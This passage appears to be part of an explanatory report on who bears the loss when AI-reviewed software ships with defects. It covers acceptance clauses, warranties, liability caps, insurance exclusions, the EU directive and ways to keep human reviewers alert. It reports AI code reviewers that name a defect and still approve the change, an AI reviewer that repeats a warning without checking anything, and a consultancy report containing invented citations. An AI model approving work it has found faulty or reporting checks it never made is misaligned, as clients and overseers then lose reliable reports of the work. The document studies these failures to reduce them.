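Proof of what the seller knew can matter a great deal, as a dispute over paprika powder shows. Adensamer's *Case 1518* summarizes a 2012 Austrian Supreme Court decision about powder that the contract barred the seller from irradiating. The buyer tested the powder for purity but not for irradiation, because the irradiation test was slow and costly. Like the operations manager's test invoices, the purity test couldn't have revealed the problem that mattered. The buyer discovered the irradiation only after testing products that contained the powder, and the court had to consider when the burden of proof under Article 40 can shift.

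### The usual clauses

Most software contracts define what counts as acceptance and limit what the supplier owes afterward, rather than leaving these questions to the general law. Section 2-316(4) of the UCC expressly allows the parties to limit remedies for breach of warranty, and the CISG lets them change almost all of its rules.

Under many contracts, acceptance begins with a test. The client has a fixed period, often 10 to 30 days, to check the work against agreed criteria. If the work fails, the supplier fixes it and the client tests it again. The criteria matter more than the length of the period. If they require only that the module produce correct invoices for 20 sample orders, a module with the year-end fault passes, and the client may have to accept it. If AI approval is one of the criteria, the reviewer's mistakes can help the supplier pass the test.

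Deemed acceptance clauses often treat a client as having accepted the work if it stays silent or starts using the work in its business. Suppliers reasonably want these clauses because a client could otherwise use the software for months without paying. But a client that believes the AI review has done most of the checking may let the acceptance period pass without testing anything.

A supplier usually promises to repair defects in accepted work if the client reports them within a warranty period, often 90 days. Many contracts make repair the only remedy. The period commonly starts at acceptance or delivery, even if the client hasn't yet been able to use every part of the work. A 90-day warranty that starts in May ends in August, so it doesn't cover a fault that first appears in January.

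A warranty period doesn't necessarily relieve the client of its duty to inspect. UNCITRAL reports a decision in which an 18-month warranty did not override the CISG's requirement to give notice within a reasonable time. A client that assumes it has 18 months to find defects could lose its rights in the second month. Courts have also generally enforced shorter notice periods that the parties agreed to, including one of eight days. However, one court rejected an illegible eight-day clause that the seller added after the contract was made.

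Two further clauses limit how much money the client can recover. A liability cap sets a maximum, commonly the contract fee or the fees from the previous 12 months. An exclusion clause rules out claims for certain kinds of loss, such as lost profits, lost data and "indirect or consequential" loss. The two sides could argue for a long time about whether the wholesaler's double credits are a direct or a consequential loss from the faulty billing module.

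American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable limits on liability, though businesses rarely succeed with that argument. Under German rules on contracts to produce a result, a contractor can't rely on a clause restricting liability for a defect if it fraudulently concealed the defect or guaranteed the relevant quality. Neither exception covers an ordinary supplier that, like its AI reviewer, missed the defect.

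Suppliers have reasons for using these clauses besides escaping the consequences of careless work. A small firm that earns $200,000 from a project can't easily insure against every loss a large client might suffer, and it would charge more if it had to. The client may be better able to bear the risk, but it can judge whether the lower price justifies that risk only if it has a realistic idea of how many defects remain.

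### A $600,000 loss

Suppose the wholesaler pays $200,000 for the module. The contract caps the firm's liability at that fee and gives a 90-day warranty from acceptance. A serious defect in live use would cost the wholesaler $600,000 after it recovers what it can from customers who received too much. Suppose also that the contract doesn't exclude this kind of loss and that repair costs don't count toward the cap. The table shows who pays, depending on when the defect appears and whether the contract entitles the wholesaler only to repairs.

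| When the defect appears | Software firm pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| In testing, before acceptance | Repair | Delay, but no loss from live use |
| Day 60, damages available | Repair and $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Day 60, repair the only remedy | Repair | $600,000 |
| Month nine, warranty the only remedy | Nothing | $600,000 and repair |
| Month nine, other claims survive | Up to $200,000 | At least $400,000 |

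The wholesaler's loss depends most on whether the defect is found before or after acceptance. Before acceptance, the wholesaler can withhold payment until the firm repairs the module, and no customer receives a double credit. If the defect is found on day 60, the wholesaler bears at least two-thirds of the loss even though the warranty is still running, because the most it can recover, apart from repairs, is what it paid for the module.

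The fault in the wholesaler's module appeared in month nine. To recover anything, the wholesaler would need a claim that outlasts the warranty, and would have to show that it gave notice in time and that the module didn't meet the contract. Showing that the module didn't meet the contract could be difficult if the specification never mentioned returns across a year end.

The expected loss depends on how likely a defect is to survive the checks. In the running example, 20 percent of deliveries have a serious defect before review. If each of these has exactly one, and 45 percent of defects escape, the wholesaler's expected loss before any recovery is:

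0.20 × 0.45 × $600,000 = $54,000

A client who multiplied the two miss rates would have assumed that only 24 percent escape:

0.20 × 0.24 × $600,000 = $28,800

The client has underestimated its expected loss by $25,200, which can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an independent tester offers to find every remaining serious defect for $40,000. The offer is worth taking because the expected loss is $54,000, but the client thinks the expected loss is $28,800 and turns the tester down.

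Recoveries from the firm don't change these figures much. If half of the escaped defects appear within the warranty period and the wholesaler gets the full $200,000 each time, it recovers $9,000 on average and still expects to lose $45,000. If only a fifth appear that early, it recovers $3,600. The lower figure may be more realistic, because ordinary use probably won't quickly reveal a defect that got past an AI reviewer, an engineer and the client's tests.

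Without the AI reviewer, the expected loss before any recovery would have been $48,000. With the stronger reviewer from the earlier table, which catches 72 percent of defects, it would be about $25,000. A client who multiplied the miss rates would still assume about $13,000.

### Whether the AI vendor would pay

The wholesaler may have trouble recovering its losses from the company that sold the AI reviewer, even though its product approved the faulty code. The first obstacle is that the wholesaler never bought anything from that company, and American courts are generally reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract with each other.

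The software firm does have a contract with the vendor, but it probably won't recover much either. Standard business terms for AI services typically disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and leave the customer responsible for checking it. They also commonly cap the vendor's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm spent $8,000 on AI review in that year, the cap would limit its recovery to about 1.3 percent of a $600,000 loss.

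Vendors have a reasonable argument for limiting their liability. They don't know whether a customer will use a review on a hobby project or a billing system, and they charge similar prices for both. A vendor that accepted full liability for every missed bug would have to charge far more. But these limits let a vendor advertise how many defects its reviewer finds while bearing almost none of the cost of those it misses.

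A client that runs its own AI review would have a contract with the vendor, but usually on the same terms, so it couldn't expect much compensation for a missed defect either.

### Professional insurance and AI exclusions

Many software firms carry professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover. It pays when the firm is legally liable to a client for faulty work, so the client can't recover more from it than the contract allows. If the warranty was the wholesaler's only remedy and has expired, neither the firm nor its insurer owes anything. If the cap applies, the insurer will generally pay no more than $200,000, even if the policy limit is higher.

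The insurance is still useful, because a small firm might not have $200,000 to pay a valid claim. These policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force rather than work done during that time, so the policy that applies to a fault discovered in January may not be the one the client saw when it signed the contract.

Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI. It applies to several kinds of cover, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Those apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage, so they matter less for a billing error.

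Whether insurance covers a claim over approved work could depend on the exact wording of the policy's AI exclusion. An exclusion for AI-generated content might not apply if people wrote the code and an AI only reviewed it, but an exclusion for any use of AI might. A supplier could therefore add an AI reviewer to reduce its mistakes and, without realizing it, lose insurance for those that remain. Other insurers, however, have started to sell cover specifically for AI failures. It's unclear how many software firms have policies that exclude AI or policies that cover its failures.

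### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would not cover a module delivered in May, because it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness.

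The directive wouldn't help the wholesaler with a later module either. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. A business that gives its customers $600,000 in unwarranted credits therefore has no claim under it.

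The directive could even increase a client's costs. Suppose a company orders control software for an electric heater it sells under its own name, and accepts the software after an AI review. A defect in the software then causes a fire that injures someone. The injured person can claim against the company, which can't use its contract with the software supplier to avoid that liability. The company can normally try to recover the money from the supplier. But the directive lets a manufacturer waive that right if the supplier is a small company, so the client should check whether its contract contains such a waiver.

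### Deloitte's partial refund

Clients sometimes get money back without a lawsuit. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 that the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid for a report. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalizes people who don't meet the conditions for welfare payments.

The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model in preparing it. Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

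In this case, the department accepted and published an AI-written report with errors that an outsider could find by looking up the references. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an AI reviewer approved the report or led the department to check it less, so the case isn't evidence about the effect of such an approval.

The department also had advantages that the wholesaler lacks. The errors were easy to prove, the newspapers were interested, and Deloitte had strong reasons to stay on good terms with a government that regularly hires consultants. A small software firm arguing privately about a date condition would feel much less pressure. Even so, Deloitte returned only part of its fee, and even a full refund of $200,000 would leave the wholesaler $400,000 short.

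## Ways to keep scrutiny and share the risk

The wholesaler would have avoided its loss if the senior engineer had tried a return across the year end, and would have lost less if its contract had covered faults that first appear in month nine. Researchers have tested some ways of keeping people alert after a machine's check, though rarely on code. Other measures have only been proposed.

| Measure | What it protects | Evidence |
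|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | The human check | Tested, but not on code review |
| Findings without a verdict | The human check, the report to the client | Proposed, with indirect evidence from code |
| Stating what nobody checked | The human check, the report to the client | Proposed, with indirect evidence from code |
| Named people with something at stake | The human check | Reminders and bonuses tested, not on code review |
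| Rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals | The human check | Proposed |
| Protective contract terms | The report to the client, the cost after acceptance | Apparently untested for AI approvals |

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The firm could hide the AI's approval from the senior engineer until she has recorded her own opinion. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can rely on a machine's answer.

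Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such steps on 199 people in 2021. Some participants had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Romeo and Conti report that these participants followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who got the suggestion with a simple explanation. When the AI was right, the groups did about equally well. But people found these steps more demanding and preferred the explanations.

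In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti also summarize, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer sometimes clung to their opinion when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much when it agreed. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but also made wrong answers more influential. Clinging to an opinion should do less harm in defect review, because an engineer and an AI reviewer can each find a different defect and both be right. But an engineer who has already written "looks fine" might still dismiss a correct warning.

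Asking people narrower questions may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's answers made people more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the ones it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. The firm could ask its engineer what the module does with a December return processed in January, and show her the AI review after she answers.

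*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results. It warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the question, and that the step may backfire if the deadline leaves no time to think. It also notes that the 2021 result doesn't establish the same effect in software review. A firm that tries this should therefore count both the extra defects its engineers find and the minutes they spend.

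### Findings, explanations and gaps

Showing the AI reviewer's findings without its verdict would keep the engineer from treating "ready to merge" as the answer. The best argument for this comes from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, in which three Claude models at three effort levels produced 495 reviews of wrong code changes. In 257 of the reviews, the model named the defect that a hidden test had exposed, but in 111 of those it approved the change anyway. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have missed 43 percent of these warnings.

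Some of those approvals may have been defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behavior that the test checked. But what a request requires is often for the client to decide. An AI reviewer might notice that the returns check ignores the previous year's credits and decide that nobody asked for more, whereas the wholesaler would know at once that the omission mattered.

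Reading an AI reviewer's findings takes time and can draw attention away from the rest of the code, as it seemed to in the 2024 review experiment. An engineer could reduce that risk by recording her own concerns before reading them.

Having the AI reviewer explain its approval may protect buyers less than having them check the work themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026), like similar work on fact-checking, treats explanations as a separate kind of remedy. It groups them with confidence scores, as measures that help people understand how reliable the AI is, and distinguishes these from measures that make people weigh the evidence themselves. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review found that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, while greater effort at verification helps. In one study it covers, heatmaps on mammograms helped radiologists when the AI was right but tended to encourage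 over-diagnosis when it was wrong. In another, complicated explanations added to people's mental load. In a study of hiring decisions by Kupfer and colleagues, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

An AI reviewer could also argue both sides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a proposal called Evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them. For the billing module, the reviewer would list reasons to think the returns code is ready and reasons to think it isn't.

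A list of what nobody checked might help people more than any explanation, because it shows them where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed all the automatic checks. Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

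In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required test, but in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One participant succeeded by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, as the task required. The participant tested this, and the code failed. A note that the example did not cover capital letters would have pointed everyone to the same test.

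Such a note is easy for a supplier to write if the supplier knows what it left out, but the note can't list cases that nobody thought of. It also doesn't guarantee that people will understand what they find. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognize the defect.

General warnings have a mixed record. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more when told the AI might make mistakes. But in an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer told to treat a draft's track record as unverified mostly repeated the warning and checked nothing. The paper cites work on AI code reviewers by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who found that removing misleading background information restored detection but warning about it did not. A supplier that uses several AI reviewers in sequence should therefore probably hide each approval from the next reviewer.

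### Responsibility, rewards and audits

A firm could put the engineer's name on each approval and make her answer for what she misses. Just reminding her that she is responsible probably wouldn't achieve much. Such a reminder had no significant effect on checking in the study by Kupfer and colleagues, and the people who missed defects on the circuit boards had also said they felt responsible.

It may matter more whether she gains or loses anything. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a rational person accepts an AI's answer when:

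P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

The engineer receives a reward for a right decision and a penalty for a wrong one. If working out the answer herself takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward and penalty add up to 10 units, she will accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. Her employer can narrow that gap by increasing the reward or penalty, or by making the code easier to check.

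Holstein and colleagues paid 180 people to identify distorted images with an AI's help, using three different payment schemes. Participants had five minutes for 30 images.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Correct | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward either way | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus for every correct independent answer | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

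The bonus for every independent answer cut acceptance the most, but accuracy fell slightly. Participants chose to answer alone and then entered the AI's answer for 45 percent of images, compared with 17 percent without a bonus. Some agreed with the AI, but others admitted they did it for the money. A firm that paid engineers per review comment might likewise get more comments without finding more defects.

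The targeted bonus worked better, especially on images where people usually beat the AI. Accuracy on those images rose from 50 to 57 percent, but the overall gain was one percentage point, and people completed fewer images. Good code review is also harder to reward than good image labeling, because it may take months to find out whether the reviewer was right.

Naming the approver also tells the next person whose judgment they are checking. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first opinions, some from an AI and some from colleagues, on 220 women. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, but the result is a reason not to let an AI approval appear under a colleague's name.

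Yu and colleagues propose three ways to counter habituation but don't test them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that no one handles too many pull requests from agents, have a second person inspect long runs of approvals, or show reviewers their own approval rates alongside the defects that later appeared.

A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer may know nothing about the wholesaler's returns policy. Long runs of approvals are also weak evidence of carelessness. If 90 percent of changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer will approve all of the next 20 about 12 percent of the time. The auditor would have to reread the code to tell whether the reviewer had been careless.

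Some indirect evidence supports showing reviewers what they missed. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their code had performed after release, and resolved 51 percent in the second round. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant got the feedback.

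The effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds, a firm that planted a known bug once a quarter to keep its engineers alert would gain very little.

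### How much to check

No supplier can check everything, and *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026) offers a simple rule for when a full check is worthwhile. In its experiment on financial briefs, each of the nine lookups in a full check cost the AI reviewer 3 minutes, so a full check cost 27. An escaped error cost 600 minutes. If q is the chance that a brief contains an error, and a full check always finds it, checking everything pays when:

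q × 600 > 27, or q > 4.5%

The experiment also measured partial checks. The reviewer got 25 flawed briefs at each number of lookups. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. The table uses those rates to calculate the average total minutes spent on checking and lost to missed errors.

| Lookups | Errors caught | Cost if 2% of briefs have errors | Cost if 5% do | Cost if 10% do |
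|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 32% | 11 | 23 | 44 |
| 3 | 48% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 9 | 100% | 27 | 27 | 27 |

One lookup is the best option when between about 1.6 and 5.9 percent of briefs have errors. It does well because the reviewer picked the line with the error about twice as often as chance would predict. When left to choose, the reviewer checked everything or nothing. This lost it only a few minutes per brief, but an engineer who thinks she has no time for a proper review may make the same mistake. A single well-chosen test, such as a return across the year end, can be worth far more than its share of a full review.

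The rule needs an accurate estimate of the error rate. In another part of the experiment, 30 percent of the briefs had errors, but the prompt gave the rate as 3 percent. The reviewer made no lookups for 29 of 40 briefs, and errors escaped in 22.5 percent of the 40, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes. A client who trusts an AI approval too much may also lose more time to missed errors than they save on checking, although the experiment tested only one AI model.

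A supplier can estimate its error rate by auditing finished work. If it checks k items thoroughly and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/k. Showing that the rate is below 4.5 percent would therefore take about 67 audits with no errors. The results apply only to the kind of work the supplier checked, so a new AI model or a different kind of project would probably require new audits.

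Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on who pays for the error. The wholesaler has $600,000 at stake, so the independent tester's $40,000 offer is worthwhile for it if the chance of a defect exceeds 6.7 percent. In the running example, the chance is 9 percent. The firm can lose at most $200,000, so for it the chance would have to exceed 20 percent. Both sides could apply the rule correctly and still disagree about whether to test.

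*Counting the Bandages* also has a mathematical model with a surprising implication for clients. Suppose a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, however long someone has already looked, and costs 600 minutes if it escapes or 10 if someone finds and repairs it. A sensible checker stops when another minute of looking costs more than it saves, which happens when the chance that an undiscovered defect remains falls to:

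5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

The point at which the checker stops doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. A better AI lets the checker stop sooner, but the client gets no fewer defects until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85 percent. Making defects twice as easy to find halves the share that escape. If people behave anything like this, a client gains more from clear requirements and ready-made tests than from a supplier's slightly better model.

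### Contract terms

The contract can change what the client learns about the review and who pays for problems the review missed. No study appears to have tested the following terms on AI-approved work, so the argument for them is based on incentives and the default rules that apply without them.

**Disclosure of the review method.** The supplier would state which AI reviewer it used and at what effort level, which files the reviewer skipped, whether it had the client's requirements, how many findings developers dismissed, and which changes no person read. Most of this is already in the supplier's records. The client may need to pay someone to interpret it, and under some sales laws a worrying disclosure could oblige the client to examine the work more closely. Both sides would have less work if the client received a short summary with every delivery and had a right to inspect the full record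 if a defect appeared.

The contract can preserve the client's claims for latent defects by providing that signing the acceptance form doesn't waive them, and that the time for reporting a defect starts when the client discovers it. It can also provide that an AI review by either side doesn't count as the client's examination. The parties could avoid arguing later about what examination was reasonable by listing the acceptance tests in advance and treating any defect those tests would miss as latent. The liability cap would still apply to these claims.

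**A longer warranty.** If the warranty had run until 60 days after the first year end, instead of for 90 days, it would have covered the wholesaler's fault and given the firm a reason to look for it. Suppose a $3,000 year-end test lowers the chance of a $200,000 claim by 10 percentage points. The test would reduce the firm's expected cost of claims by $20,000 under the longer warranty, but by nothing under the 90-day one, which ends before the fault can appear.

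The wholesaler could hold back 10 percent of the fee, or $20,000, until the January invoices come out correctly. It would then have some money in hand without suing anyone, but that sum is tiny compared with a $600,000 loss. The holdback is also a weaker incentive than it looks, because the same test would save the supplier only $2,000 of the held-back payment on average, which is less than the test costs. A holdback is most useful alongside a warranty, because it gives the supplier a reason to respond when the buyer reports a problem.

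**The client's own sample checks.** Checking a random sample helps estimate how common defects are but is a poor way to find a rare one. If one of the module's 140 changes is faulty, a random sample of 14 has only a 10 percent chance of including it. The wholesaler would do better to choose test cases where a mistake would be expensive, such as refunds, price changes and the first day of a financial year. Its operations manager could write those cases without reading any code. The contract should state that a sample check doesn't waive claims about the rest.

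### What suppliers say against this

The most serious objection to a longer warranty is its price. In the running example, the module has a 9 percent chance of containing an escaped defect. If four-fifths of such defects appear before the longer warranty expires, rather than one-fifth under the shorter one, the firm's expected payout rises from $3,600 to $14,400. The firm would have to charge at least $10,800 more, or about 5 percent of its fee, before allowing for repairs.

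On average, the wholesaler would get back only the extra it paid for the term. The term is worth having if it makes the firm more careful, or if the wholesaler would rather pay a little more than risk a large loss. A client that can easily absorb the loss might sensibly take the lower price.

Small suppliers also have legitimate worries about cash and insurance. A firm with a few employees may need the final $20,000 to pay salaries, and a client could invent a complaint to avoid releasing it. Holding the money in an independent account, with a precise condition for its release, would help. A higher liability cap is the only contract term that would let the wholesaler recover any of the $400,000 it otherwise can't, but the supplier might be unable to buy insurance for the higher cap.

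Suppliers can also fairly object to paying for every fault that appears later. The client may have described its returns policy wrongly, or another contractor may have changed the code. A warranty should exclude those cases, and the supplier will need to keep a copy of what it delivered.

Finally, a supplier might argue that the human review a client wants was never very good. *The End of Code Review* cites research by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft, who concluded that code reviews there mostly spread knowledge and improve maintainability and seldom catch deep logic errors. This is a good reason not to pay for a human signature alone, but a less convincing reason to drop human checking. A client can ask for specific tests instead of a signature, and people caught many of the bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues before the code was merged.

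### When AI approval may be enough

For some work, a human check costs more than the defects it would prevent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* provides data for estimating when this is the case. The wrong changes it used had all passed a project's ordinary tests, and stricter tests suggest that about 17 percent of changes that pass ordinary tests are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort approved 26 of 55 wrong changes and 33 of 35 correct ones, so its approval would lower the chance that a change is wrong from about 17 percent to about 9 percent.

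The AI review cost less than 10 cents. Suppose an engineer then spent ten minutes on each approved change and caught a third of the remaining defects. She would spend 1,000 minutes per 100 changes and prevent about three defects, so her review would save time only if a defect took more than about five and a half hours to fix. A wrong label on a help page takes a few minutes to fix, so the firm should let the AI alone approve changes to such pages.

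Leaving such changes to the AI might also improve human review of everything else, because an engineer with 20 fewer pull requests in her queue has more time for the returns code. This is plausible but untested. Yang and colleagues support review by AI alone only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Tools such as GitHub's let a team restrict AI approvals to certain files.

The Swedish breast-screening trial, in which people safely did less checking, also looked at how serious the later cancers were. Women whose screening used AI were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A firm that drops human review for some changes should record both the number and the severity of the defects that get through.

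The firm also has to decide in advance which changes qualify, and whoever wrote a change shouldn't make that decision, because a one-line edit to a table of tax rates looks as harmless as a spelling correction. Defects must also be found quickly, because an inexpensive mistake may become costly if nobody notices it for eight months. And the client has to be able to undo the consequences. The software firm could restore the old returns code in minutes, but several hundred customers would already have received their second credit.
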